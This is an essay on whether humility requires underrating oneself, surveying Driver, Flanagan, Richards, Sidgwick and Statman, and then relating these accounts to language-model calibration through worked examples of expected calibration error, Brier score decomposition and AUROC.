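# Humility as accurate self-assessment, and whether it is only calibration

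## Why philosophers ask whether humble people must misjudge themselves

Humility and modesty are character traits that show in how people regard their own merits and limits. Someone who boasts lacks them, and so does someone who keeps quiet but is plainly very pleased with himself. Philosophers since antiquity have disagreed about whether these traits are virtues. Since the late 1980s they have argued mostly about what a humble person believes about herself, particularly whether she must think less of herself than the facts warrant. Many writers treat the two words as names for one trait. Among those who separate them, some hold that only humility involves underrating oneself and others hold that only modesty does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* (2018) records.

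The mathematician Maryam Mirzakhani, who in August 2014 became the first woman to win the Fields Medal, is a useful example. Many regard the medal as the highest honour in mathematics. Her doctoral thesis had led to papers in three of the field's top journals, and a colleague called one of her later results, a collaboration with Alex Eskin, "probably the theorem of the decade" in her area. Yet when she described her contribution to one research problem for Quanta Magazine's *A Tenacious Explorer of Abstract Surfaces* (2014), she laughed, hesitated and said, "To be honest, I don't think I've had a very huge contribution." When the email about the medal arrived, she assumed that someone had hacked the sender's account. But she also described herself as "quite confident, in some sense", and she stayed with some problems for more than a decade.

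Her humility involved a mistake only if she sincerely thought her work less important than it was. She may instead have known its importance and measured it against everything she still could not prove. Or she may have known it but found it dull to talk about, or thought it rude to agree with her admirers. The article does not name the research problem, so her remark may even have been a fair description of a small part in a joint effort.

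### Driver's underestimation account

The philosopher Julia Driver argued in 1989 that modest people always underrate themselves, and her paper set off the modern debate. She reasoned that a person who underrates herself is to some degree ignorant of her own worth. Since modesty is a virtue, she concluded that at least one virtue rests on ignorance.

In *The Virtues of Ignorance*, a chapter of *Uneasy Virtue*, Driver (2001) extended the claim to other traits, including blind charity (seeing only the good in others), impulsive courage and a kind of forgiveness. Modesty remained the central example. The chapter opens with Sherlock Holmes telling Watson that he cannot count modesty among the virtues, because underestimating oneself departs from the truth as much as exaggerating one's powers does. Driver thinks Holmes is right that modesty involves underestimating oneself, but wrong to conclude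 that it is not a virtue.

On Driver's account, modest people underrate themselves only slightly. If Albert Einstein had thought himself a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century, he would have been modest in Driver's sense while still having a very high opinion of himself. Driver does not want to call a woman modest if she has simply never noticed her own talent, because she might become conceited once she noticed it. The modest person must have a standing disposition to miss the truth about her merits, unintentionally, even when the evidence is available. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) quotes the book's description of such a person as "simply insensitive to her own merit".

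Driver explains why misjudging oneself could be admirable with a theory on which a trait is a virtue if it systematically produces more good than harm for other people. Someone who spends little time ranking herself against her colleagues provokes less envy and less pointless competition. On this theory, an error can be part of a good character if it is the kind that makes life better for the people nearby.

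In *Modesty, Asymmetry, and Hypocrisy*, Maes gives two counterexamples to Driver's definition of modesty. Suppose the world's greatest philosopher misjudges his colleagues and so underrates himself, but tells his students that he is an incredibly gifted thinker and expects applause when he next walks in. He satisfies the definition, but nobody would call him modest, which shows fairly clearly that underrating oneself is not enough for modesty. Now suppose a student wins a prize, and the jury, the press and the other contestants all assure him that his article was by far the best. He can hardly fail to know it, but he can still be modest about it. This case is a more serious problem for Driver, because even one modest person who knows exactly how good he is would refute the claim that modesty always requires underrating oneself.

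Driver can fall back on a weaker claim. In a comment on *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, she explained that her larger aim was to refute the view that virtue never involves ignorance, and that a single case would technically be enough. Even if some modest people know their worth, the Aristotelian still has a problem if others do not and their modesty is nonetheless a virtue.

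### Aristotle, Sidgwick and the demand for truth

The problem arises because Aristotle and his modern followers tie every virtue to practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what is good for oneself and others. A journalist who wants to expose a powerful businessman may fear what he will do to her. To act courageously, on this view, she must master her fear and also see correctly that the truth about him is worth the danger. Knowing what the situation calls for is part of the virtue. Driver's modest person, however, misjudges herself because of the trait people praise her for.

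In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle admires the person who deserves great honours and knows it, and he criticizes people who underrate themselves. The unduly humble man, he writes, "seems also not to know himself". He is neither foolish nor malicious, but he deprives himself of good things he deserves and holds back from noble undertakings because he thinks himself unworthy of them. Aristotle considers this failing both more common and worse than vanity.

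*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* defends the Aristotelian side by asking what the modest person fails to know. If it is something worth knowing, her ignorance looks like a defect. A person who hopes to adopt an orphan ought to know how good a home she can offer, and when a student underestimates how clever she is, the people who care about her try to correct her. If it is something trivial, not knowing it is no intellectual defect, and an Aristotelian can call modesty a virtue without conceding anything. Driver might reply that modesty is a virtue because of its good effects. The paper answers that this would be circular, because she used the claim that modesty is a virtue to argue for judging traits by their effects. That seems right as an objection to her case against Aristotle, but it doesn't apply to a reader who already judges traits by their effects for other reasons.

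A century before Driver, the English moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised the same difficulty in *Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that people generally say humility prescribes a low opinion of our own merits, which is a strange instruction if those merits are high. He considered the reply that however good we are, someone is better and everyone falls short of the ideal, so we should make those comparisons and dwell on our faults. Sidgwick rejected this reply because people have to compare themselves accurately with the average person when they decide what work to take up or what position to aim for. He held that in opinions about ourselves, as in all others, "we ought to aim at nothing but Truth", and underrating oneself seemed to him as irrational as overrating oneself, even though more people are prone to overrating.

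Sidgwick concluded that humility restrains the pleasure of admiring oneself, which can make a person stop trying to improve, and the urge to demand signs of respect from others. In his view, humility does not govern opinions at all, so a humble person may know precisely how good she is.

### Three things an account has to explain

Driver set out conditions that any account of modesty should meet, and most later writers have accepted them as the terms of the debate.

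A person can be modest only about a good quality she really has, such as intelligence, success or looks. Philosophers therefore call modesty a "dependent virtue", although a few deny that it is one. Driver's account meets this condition easily, since nobody can underrate a merit she does not have.

People can be falsely modest, playing down their achievements while privately thinking themselves superior. An account of modesty based only on behaviour could not distinguish them from people who are really modest. Driver distinguishes the two by what they believe. Scott Woodcock, reviewing a later exchange between Driver and another philosopher, G. F. Schueler, reports that she counts people as falsely modest if they understate their worth in public while knowing full well how good they are. Other accounts can use a different criterion, such as what a person feels or pays attention to, but they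 all need something besides behaviour.

The third condition is the oddest. "I am modest" sounds self-defeating in a way that "I am compassionate" does not. Driver's explanation is that to say I underrate my talent as a pianist, I would have to believe I am more talented than I believe I am, and nobody with consistent beliefs can do that. If I discovered the error, I would correct it. "I am modest" therefore resembles "It is raining, but I do not believe it", which could be true but which no one can sensibly assert.

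This is probably the best single argument for her account, but it is weaker than it looks. *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* offers another explanation, in which the modest person has taken to heart that she is one person among moral equals and so does not dwell on her own merits. Volunteering "I am modest" sounds wrong because it shows her dwelling on them. She might still admit, with some hesitation, that she is modest if an innocent person's safety depended on a correct answer. Hughes (2022), in *Demystifying Humility's Paradoxes*, goes further and denies that there is a real paradox. He imagines a doctoral student looking for a humble supervisor. She has seen a professor play down his achievements and heard from his colleagues and students that he is humble. She asks him whether he is, and he says yes. It would be strange for her to treat that answer as proof that everyone was mistaken.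 If humble people can sometimes truthfully say that they are humble, the sentence sounds strange mostly because of when people say it, and a theory can explain that without making ignorance part of humility.

### Requiring the truth and forbidding only overrating

Many of Driver's critics wanted to keep modesty as a virtue without requiring ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls their views accuracy accounts and divides them into strong and weak versions.

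A strong accuracy account requires true beliefs, so a person who is wrong about the relevant facts is not modest, even if her error makes her pleasant. Aaron Ben-Ze'ev, for example, holds that modest people know that everyone has the same moral worth and that their talents do not give them more. In *Modesty without Illusion*, Jason Brennan proposes that the modest person judges herself against an ideal and other people against what is normal, and judges correctly in both cases. This is close to the reply that Sidgwick rejected.

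A weak accuracy account of modesty requires neither that people misjudge themselves nor that they judge themselves correctly. The version that matters most here forbids only overrating oneself. Suppose three physicists are equally brilliant, but the first ranks herself slightly too low, the second ranks herself correctly, and the third ranks herself too high. For Driver, only the first can be modest. If modesty requires an accurate estimate of one's ability, only the second can be. If it requires only that one not overrate oneself, the first and second can both be modest, but the third cannot.

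The Stanford Encyclopedia puts two philosophers in this last camp, Owen Flanagan, who writes about modesty, and Norvin Richards, who writes about humility. Flanagan fits well, since he allows that a modest person may underrate herself, though "ideally" she will not. Richards fits less well because he seems to require accuracy. He describes humility as "having an accurate sense of oneself", firm enough to withstand pressure to think too much of oneself.

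The weak version also supports Driver more than its defenders may have wanted. If someone who underrates herself can still be modest, then a virtue can exist alongside ignorance, which is nearly all that Driver's weaker claim requires. On the weak version, however, her ignorance contributes nothing to her modesty, so she could learn the truth about her merits, accept it, and remain just as modest.

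The choice between these accounts matters in practice for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which can give a probability that their answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its results, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Driver's account would require a modest model to be somewhat underconfident, so calibrating it would remove its modesty. On Sidgwick's account, the model's estimates would not show whether it was humble. But if humility requires only that one's view of oneself be accurate, or at least not too high, a calibrated model may seem fully humble. The question is whether a model could be perfectly calibrated and still lack something that humility requires.

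## What Flanagan and Richards say humility is

Norvin Richards published his account in "Is Humility a Virtue?" (1988), a year before Driver argued that modest people underrate themselves, and Owen Flanagan wrote his in reply to Driver. According to Maes, the two reached basically the same conclusion independently. But Flanagan wanted to show, against Driver, that a modest person can know how good she is, while Richards wanted to detach humility from a religious tradition that tells people to think badly of themselves. The common summary that both philosophers equate humility with an accurate view of oneself is wrong about Flanagan and leaves out half of what Richards says.

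### Flanagan's two kinds of ignorance

In *Virtue and Ignorance*, Flanagan (1990) distinguished two kinds of ignorance that a modest person might have, which he called weak and strong. Weak ignorance is not knowing how good her qualities and achievements are, and strong ignorance is not knowing that she is modest. A pianist who plays better than she thinks is ignorant in the weak sense. A pianist who has never realised that she is modest about her playing is ignorant in the strong sense, even if she knows exactly how well she plays.

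On Driver's account, weak ignorance implies strong ignorance. A pianist who knew that she was underrating her playing would correct the estimate, so Driver concluded, in a line that Hughes quotes, "I can be modest, but I cannot know it." Flanagan still needed two replies, because someone could reject weak ignorance and accept strong ignorance. She might hold that modest people know how good they are, but that they can't notice their own modesty without admiring themselves for it.

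Flanagan answers the claim about weak ignorance with the non-overestimation account. Its central statement, quoted in Morgan's *Humility and the Transcendent* (2001), is that a modest person "may well have a perfectly accurate sense" of what she has achieved and how good she is, as long as she does not overrate either. He adds that modesty and realism about oneself "are perfectly compatible".

In the version of the essay in his 1996 book *Self Expressions*, he illustrates this with the fastest runner in the world. On Driver's account, she could be modest about her speed only if she kept believing, despite her recorded times, that she was a little slower than she is. Flanagan thinks she can be modest while knowing that nobody is faster, perhaps because she considers this "less significant than others do" or believes she owes it largely to luck.

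These are separate explanations. One runner could think that speed matters very little and still take full credit for hers. Another could think that speed matters enormously but attribute hers to long legs and a good coach. Both runners have true beliefs about their rank, but something other than those beliefs makes them modest.

Driver could reply that if being the fastest runner in the world matters as much as the fans think, then a runner who thinks it matters less is underrating her achievement. She would be mistaken about the importance of her speed instead of the speed itself. Flanagan's example still works, because the fans may be wrong. People do make too much of races, and an athlete who sees that understands her achievement better than her admirers do. This defense works less well for achievements that nobody exaggerates. A scientist whose vaccine has saved millions of lives would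 be mistaken to think that this matters less than people suppose. She could still say that luck had a lot to do with it. If it didn't, Flanagan can still call her modest, since she does not overrate herself, but he can no longer explain what is modest about her.

His reply to the claim about strong ignorance, as quoted by Hughes, is that it would be "extremely odd, counterintuitive, and moralistic" to disqualify a person from being modest because she knew she was. This is an appeal to intuition, which a reader with Driver's intuitions need not share, but it fits the rest of his view. If modesty requires only that one's self-estimate not be too high, a runner could compare her opinion of herself as a runner with her times, find that it was not too high, and conclude that she was modest. Learning that she was modest would not raise her opinion of herself as a runner.

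On Flanagan's account, people can also try to become modest by learning to stop overrating themselves. Morgan points out that people cannot consciously aim at modesty on Driver's account, because nobody can deliberately form a belief that they know to be false.

### Whether most people overrate themselves

Flanagan thinks most people need this lesson. He grants that some people systematically underrate themselves, but he thinks they are rare and calls most of us "immodest overestimators". This empirical premise supports his claim that modesty is valuable, since there would be little reason to praise people for not overrating themselves if they managed it without effort. It does not support his definition of modesty, which could be correct even if nobody overrated themselves.

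The evidence comes from social psychology. Maes quotes the finding that "most people dramatically overestimate themselves across a wide variety of situations", and later summaries of the research broadly agree. Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect*, which reviews decades of studies, reports that people overrate themselves and that the average person claims to be above average in skill. It also reports that people's ratings of their own aptitude are at best modestly related to their performance, and that other people can often predict a person's results better than she can. If everyone overrated herself by the same amount, the ratings would still rank people correctly. The weak relation means that many people also misjudge how they compare with others, and some of them may well rate themselves too low.

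Difficult tasks complicate the premise further. The psychologist Justin Kruger reported in 1999 that students tended to rate themselves above average at easy things, such as driving and using a computer mouse, but below average at hard ones, such as juggling and computer programming. He argued that people think mainly about how well they do something themselves and forget that others find it just as easy or as hard. In 2008 Don Moore and Paul Healy found that people can overrate and underrate themselves at the same time. After a hard quiz, people tended to overestimate their own scores but believe they had done worse than others. After an easy quiz, they tended to underestimate their scores but believe they had done better than others.

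Suppose a contestant gets two answers right on a ten-question quiz about an obscure subject. She thinks she got four right and that the other contestants averaged five, but they also averaged two. She has overrated her score and underrated her rank. Flanagan's condition forbids overestimating one's accomplishments and worth, but his definition does not settle whether score or rank is the relevant measure, so it is unclear whether she meets it. This matters most for the people philosophers usually discuss when they write about humility, because mathematicians, champion athletes and prizewinning authors do things that almost everyone finds hard.

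So the premise is true of many everyday abilities and of people's estimates of their own scores on hard tasks, but false of many comparisons with other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly criticizes two other philosophers, Philippa Foot and Michael Slote, who treat humility as a corrective to a general tendency to think too highly of ourselves. It notes that neither offers evidence for this tendency, and that whether it exists may depend on context, skill level, culture and temperament.

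Flanagan also writes that the modest person sees better than most "how the base rates work". A base rate is the frequency of something in a whole population, such as the share of applicants who get a job. Morgan objects that Flanagan never says which base rates he means, and argues that the account needs them to show that human beings are equal in worth and that their worth is fairly low. On a simpler reading, Flanagan means that the modest person knows how common her achievements are. A young novelist who knows how many people have written a promising first book will make less of having written one herself, and she doesn't need a view about the worth of humanity to do this.

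### Richards and proper perspective

Richards, who taught philosophy at the University of Alabama, was more concerned with what humility had meant to religious writers. In an encyclopedia entry that Morgan quotes at length, he describes a tradition that treats everything good about you as a gift from God and everything bad about you as your own fault. You should be grateful for the good, but you cannot properly be proud of it. A high opinion of yourself would always be too high, because you would be taking credit you had not earned.

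Richards noticed that this tradition requires people to judge themselves truthfully. If its picture of human beings is right, a dim view of oneself is, in his words, "the accurate view, the view which did not overestimate". Augustine insisted on the same point in *On Nature and Grace*, where he agreed with his opponent Pelagius that humility belongs on the side of truth. Richards keeps the demand for truth but drops the picture of human beings as "contemptible" and "foul", which leaves the idea that humility is "a matter of having oneself in proper perspective". For a person with real merits, that perspective need not be depressing. Richards calls the tradition Roman Catholic, and Morgan fairly adds that there are other Christian views of human nature.

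Richards explains what he means by perspective with an example from his own profession. A leading journal has just accepted your article. It has never accepted your work before, and this is much better than anything you managed earlier in your career, so you are pleased. But you could also compare your work with that of your colleagues, of contemporaries at similar institutions, or of the leading philosophers of the day. Or you could compare it with the *Nicomachean Ethics*, or with the theory of descriptions, Bertrand Russell's analysis of phrases such as "the present King of France", which many philosophers regard as a model of how to do philosophy.

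Your first thought, that the article is the best thing you have done, is still true after you think about Aristotle. You have learned nothing new about the article's quality, but you make less of it. If you look only at your own earlier work, you may start to feel like an important philosopher. The other comparisons make that harder to believe.

Sidgwick objected to comparing oneself with an ideal partly because people need to compare themselves with ordinary competitors when they decide what work to take up. The example also avoids this part of his objection, because Richards's list includes ordinary competitors. A scholar deciding whether to apply for a better post should compare herself with contemporaries at similar institutions, not Aristotle. But Richards gives no general rule for choosing among the comparisons, which leaves "proper perspective" vague. A scholar can compare herself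 accurately with others and still be conceited if she picks the comparisons that flatter her.

The other half of Richards's account is that the self-estimate must be firm. In his 1988 article, a humble person's view of herself must be accurate and also "sufficiently firm to resist pressures toward incorrect revisions", in Morgan's quotation. Maes's quotation of the same passage includes the direction of the pressure, which is "to think too much of oneself". Because the pressures to be resisted are toward "incorrect" revisions, Richards does not require humble people to be stubborn about their self-estimates. A scholar who has good evidence that her article is better than she thought can raise her opinion of it without losing any humility, though she would lose some if she raised it because the editor had bought her dinner.

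Praise can be both evidence and flattery, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Other people often predict our performance better than we do, so a person who ignored all praise would lose some of her best evidence. Meeting the firmness condition therefore requires judging which praise to believe.

In the book *Humility*, Richards (1992) redefined humility as an inclination to keep one's accomplishments and traits "in unexaggerated perspective, even if stimulated to exaggerate". This definition describes how a person tends to respond, so firmness is no longer an extra feature of an accurate belief. It also replaces "accurate" with "unexaggerated", which is weaker because someone who thinks her article is slightly worse than it is has not exaggerated anything.

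Richards's publisher summarises the book as arguing that humble people understand themselves and what they have done "too clearly to be inclined to exaggeration". On that description they still see themselves accurately, so we shouldn't conclude that Richards had changed his mind about accuracy. Their clear view of themselves keeps their estimate firm, and flattery does not tempt them much. The publisher also lists underestimating one's accomplishments among the things that people often confuse with humility. Richards is denying here that humility consists in underrating oneself, which leaves open whether someone who underrates herself can be humble.

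The book also applies humility to more than talents and achievements. For Richards, being humble includes having reasonable beliefs about one's moral entitlements, and knowing how to treat other people and what treatment to expect from them. The book has chapters on mistreatment, compassion, envy and jealousy, paternalism, and living simply. Humility matters to mistreatment because a man who thinks himself very important will regard a colleague's failure to greet him as a serious insult and find it hard to forgive. Even if he knows exactly how good he is at his job, he is mistaken about what other people owe him.

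### Level, significance and firmness

The two accounts contain three separate requirements. They concern the level of a person's self-estimate (how good she thinks she is), its significance (how much she thinks being that good matters and what she thinks it entitles her to), and its firmness (whether it would hold up if people flattered her).

A person can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose three runners each correctly believe they are the fastest in the world at their distance. The first thinks this makes her a superior human being whom waiters should serve first, so she is right about her level but wrong about its significance. The second is right about both today, but only because she has been training alone in the mountains. Her self-estimate is not firm, because a week of television interviews would inflate it. The third would have the same opinion of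 herself after the interviews as before.

| | Flanagan | Richards |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Must not be too high | Accurate (1988); unexaggerated (1992) |
| Significance | Explains why the runner is modest, but the definition does not mention it | Belongs to having oneself in perspective |
| Firmness | No requirement | Must withstand pressure to think too much of oneself |

Flanagan's condition on level rules out only overestimation, so a superb runner who thinks herself mediocre can still be modest. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Flanagan calls underestimation a "relatively rare defect" and says that modesty would ideally be free of it.

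The common summary gets this wrong, and even careful writers make the mistake. Morgan correctly reports that Flanagan's modest person "may well" see herself accurately, but a few lines later describes her as someone who "both knows the truth and incorporates it accurately into her self-evaluation". The second description requires the accuracy that the first only permits. If the second were right, a superb runner who thought herself merely very good could not be modest, and Flanagan's view would exclude the people Driver admires.

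The summary fits Richards better, at least for the 1988 article, but it omits firmness. Flanagan's stated definition gives no grounds for denying that the runner who has been training in the mountains is modest, since she does not overrate herself. Richards can deny that she is humble, because a little flattery would change her mind. His verdict seems better, since we would not normally call someone humble if her good sense about herself depended on nobody praising her. Flanagan could avoid the problem by saying that modesty is a lasting trait, which a person has only if she does not tend to overrate herself, but he would then be adopting something like the firmness condition.

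It is less clear whether Flanagan's definition covers significance. He could argue that it does, because a runner who thinks her speed makes her a superior person is overestimating her worth. That argument depends largely on whether "worth" means how good someone is at something or how much she matters as a person. Later philosophers have made significance central. McMullin (2010), in *A Modest Proposal*, holds that modest people understand how far their accomplishments ought to define their value. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *Virtue and Salience*, argue that modesty depends on what a person finds salient, meaning what catches her attention, rather than on what she believes. On their view, two people could agree on every fact about their merits but differ in modesty because only one of them keeps thinking about hers.

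Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. It has an obvious connection only with level, and even there it differs from Flanagan's condition. A language model that gave a 60% probability to answers that were right 80% of the time would be badly calibrated, but it would still meet Flanagan's condition because it would not be overrating its answers.

### Statman's extraordinary man

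The philosopher Daniel Statman argued in 1992 that talk of perspective does not help with people who really are exceptional. He imagined a man who is pleasant, benevolent, clever, sensitive, good-looking, brave and a good father, and who has achieved a great deal through courage and hard work. In the passage quoted in a comment on Philosophy, et cetera, Statman asks what it would mean for this man to keep his qualities in perspective, and whose perspective it would be. Ordinary people find him extraordinary, "and indeed, he is". If he sees himself accurately, he ought to conclude that he is extraordinary, which does not sound humble.

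Hughes sets out the dilemma behind this. An exceptionally worthy person either knows his worth or does not. If he knows it, Statman argues, he cannot be modest, because his worth is so high. If he does not know it, any modesty he has rests on ignorance and cannot be a virtue. Driver would reply that modesty resting on ignorance can be a virtue. Flanagan and Richards have to reject Statman's claim instead and explain how someone can know that he is exceptional and still be modest.

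One explanation is that everyone's worth is low on a large enough scale, so an extraordinary man who sees himself accurately will have a low opinion of himself. But another critic, G. F. Schueler, objected that this "might just be false for some people and some accomplishments". Statman and Schueler also point out that a low view of human worth fits easily into Jewish and Christian thought. If perspective produces humility only in people who hold such a view, Richards relies on the religious premise he rejected. Morgan accepts this argument but concludes, following Iris Murdoch and Simone Weil, that humility needs a reality beyond the natural world, next to which even the most accomplished person sees how fragile and dependent she is.

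Another explanation uses Brennan's idea that modest people measure themselves against an ideal. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *modest and immodest patriotism* (2010), the modest person attends to the gap between himself and the ideal, while the immodest person attends to the gap between himself and those below him. Statman's man surely falls short of perfection, so he has something to be humble about, but he also stands far above most people. The explanation therefore needs a reason why he should dwell on the first fact rather than the second. The passage's reason is that attending to the ideal drives him to come closer to it, while looking down on others can make him arrogant. That is a good reason, but a practical one, since he could assess himself accurately while dwelling on either fact.

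The best reply is that the man is extraordinary and may know it without being immodest. Statman assumes that a modest person must have a fairly low opinion of himself, but neither Flanagan nor Richards says so. The man must instead avoid making too much of his merits. Hughes gives the example of an Olympic swimmer who has just won a gold medal and believes that she outperformed her competitors. This belief is true and does not count against her humility. Thinking that she was better than them as a person would, but that does not follow from having swum faster.

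Statman's man is a harder case than the swimmer because some of his merits are moral. He is kinder and braver than most people, so it is less clear that he would be wrong to think himself a better person. Stephen Hare framed this as a puzzle in 1996. A humble person believes that all people have equal moral worth, but if she is morally outstanding and knows it, she also believes that she is morally superior to most. Hare's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, separates a person's moral worth as a person, which is the same for everyone and never changes, from her worth as a moral person, which depends on how well she lives. Statman's man can then think that he has lived better than his neighbour and also that his neighbour's pain, time and interests matter as much as his own. Statman similarly holds that modest people think of their superior qualities as separate from their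 moral status.

This reply to Statman raises a problem for Flanagan and Richards because it assumes that people are morally equal, which nobody can establish by assessing his own talents more carefully. Aaron Ben-Ze'ev objected to Flanagan that a person can estimate her worth accurately and still be immodest if she considers other people her inferiors. According to Morgan, Richards seems to take equality as a basic assumption, and Flanagan perhaps does too. Morgan doubts that anyone can justify it without appealing to something beyond the natural world, and cites Weil's claim that people are unequal in all their dealings with the things of this world. But many moral philosophers with no religious commitments accept that people are morally equal, and the reply requires only that this be true. Still, the reply makes the extraordinary man's humility depend on a moral belief about other people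 as well as an accurate opinion of himself.

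## What calibration measures and what it misses

Of everything that Flanagan and Richards ask of a humble person, the level of her self-estimate is the easiest to check, because someone can count how often she turns out to be right. Meteorologists have scored weather forecasts this way for decades, and computer scientists now do the same with the answers of language models. Formally, a language model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct:

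P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration does not require accuracy. A model that gets only 20% of its answers right is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 20%.

### Four versions of one model

Suppose four versions of a model answer 100 questions. They all give the same answers, 70 of which are right, and differ only in the confidence they assign to them.

| Version | Confidence | Correct answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
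|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% every time | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 50 questions, 50% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, and 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C | 95% every time | 70 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.2725 |
| D | 50% every time | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Versions A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps find the mistakes. Someone with time to check half of the answers can check the 50 that B rates at 50% and catch 25 of the 30 errors. With A's answers, she can only pick 50 at random, and she will catch about 15.

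The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number, aₖ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and cₖ is their average confidence. All of C's answers fall into one bin, with 95% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its error is 0.25.

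This formula does not measure the direction of the gap. Flanagan forbids only overrating oneself, so version D meets his condition and version C does not. Researchers who care about direction report average confidence minus accuracy, which is +25 percentage points for C and −20 for D.

A low calibration error is also easy to obtain. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can bring the error close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as version A does.

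The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, does distinguish A from B. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and an answer with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way. B's total is therefore 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.25 = 17, or 0.17 per question.

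The score also rewards honesty. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The model's report affects only the first term, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting exactly q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

### What the Brier score mixes together

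In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

In these formulas, a is the accuracy over all the questions, and each group k contains answers with the same confidence. Calibration error now squares the gaps that the earlier formula averaged. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) defines resolution as the variance of the success rate across levels of confidence, so it is high if answers with different confidence differ in how often they are right. Uncertainty is greatest when the model gets half the questions right and falls to zero if it gets all of them wrong, so it is not the same as the difficulty of the question set, though people often describe it that way.

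All four versions have an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Version A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is also 0.21. Version B has no calibration error either, but its two groups are right 90% and 50% of the time, each 20 points from the average. This gives it a resolution of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.17. Versions C and D have no resolution, and their calibration errors of 0.0625 and 0.04 raise their scores to 0.2725 and 0.25.

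A forecaster can have the highest possible resolution and still be wrong every time. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. Her resolution is that high because anyone who reversed her forecasts would always be right. Her calibration error is also the highest possible, and her Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

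Many researchers therefore use another measure, AUROC, which does take direction into account. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Versions A, C and D score 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores about 0.74. A version of B that gave 95% and 55% would be overconfident by five points on every question but still score the same, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence.

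Because uncertainty depends on the model's own accuracy, a model can earn a good Brier score without knowing much about its mistakes. A model that got 95% of the questions right and always gave 95% as its confidence would score 0.0475, far better than B, although it would be just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. This complicates the results of *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and called the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question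 scored 0.105.

The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right and Gemini got 82.7%, so these similar scores have different uncertainty terms, about 0.208 for her and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence lowered her score by about 0.103, while Gemini's lowered its score by only 0.040. One volunteer is a small sample, but her confidence seems to have distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than Gemini's did.

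In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) avoid this problem. They asked six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and had them estimate the probability of each event without looking anything up. They compared each model with a forecaster that, like version A, gives every event the same probability, the share of events that actually happened. On events after the models' training data ended, this forecaster scored 0.216, and the four Claude models, the newest of which was Sonnet 4.6, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Their improvement of 0.024 to 0.033 equals their resolution minus their calibration error, and is smaller than the 0.04 gap between A and B. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nobody knows the overall rate until the events are over. Even so, a good guess at the average would have matched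 most of the models' performance.

### Calibration needs many cases, chosen questions and known outcomes

Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so a single answer can show that a model is miscalibrated only if the model gave it 0% or 100% confidence and was wrong. Version B gets five of its fifty 90% answers wrong, as calibration at 90% requires. If all fifty had been right, it would have been underconfident. Calibration also does not determine how confident a model should be in a particular answer. On each of B's harder questions, A gives 70% and B gives 50%, yet both are perfectly calibrated over the full set of 100.

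Researchers also need many answers at each level of confidence to measure calibration. A calibrated model that gave 70% confidence to 20 answers would often get 12 or 16 right instead of 14. Because the expected calibration error counts every such gap as an error, small samples make well-calibrated models look worse than they are.

The result also depends on which questions the test includes. On only the 50 questions that B finds hard, version A would still report 70% but get only 50% right, so it would be overconfident by 20 points. On the other 50, it would be underconfident by 20 points. These errors cancel only if the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question. Version B would be calibrated on the full set and on each half.

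This problem also occurs with real models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured the confidence of models that judge whether a text contains false or unsupported claims. Among those it calls decision models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model 15%. A statement such as "this model is overconfident by eight points" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test. The test conditions matter too, since a score from neutral exam questions does not show how confident the model would be after a user had praised it.

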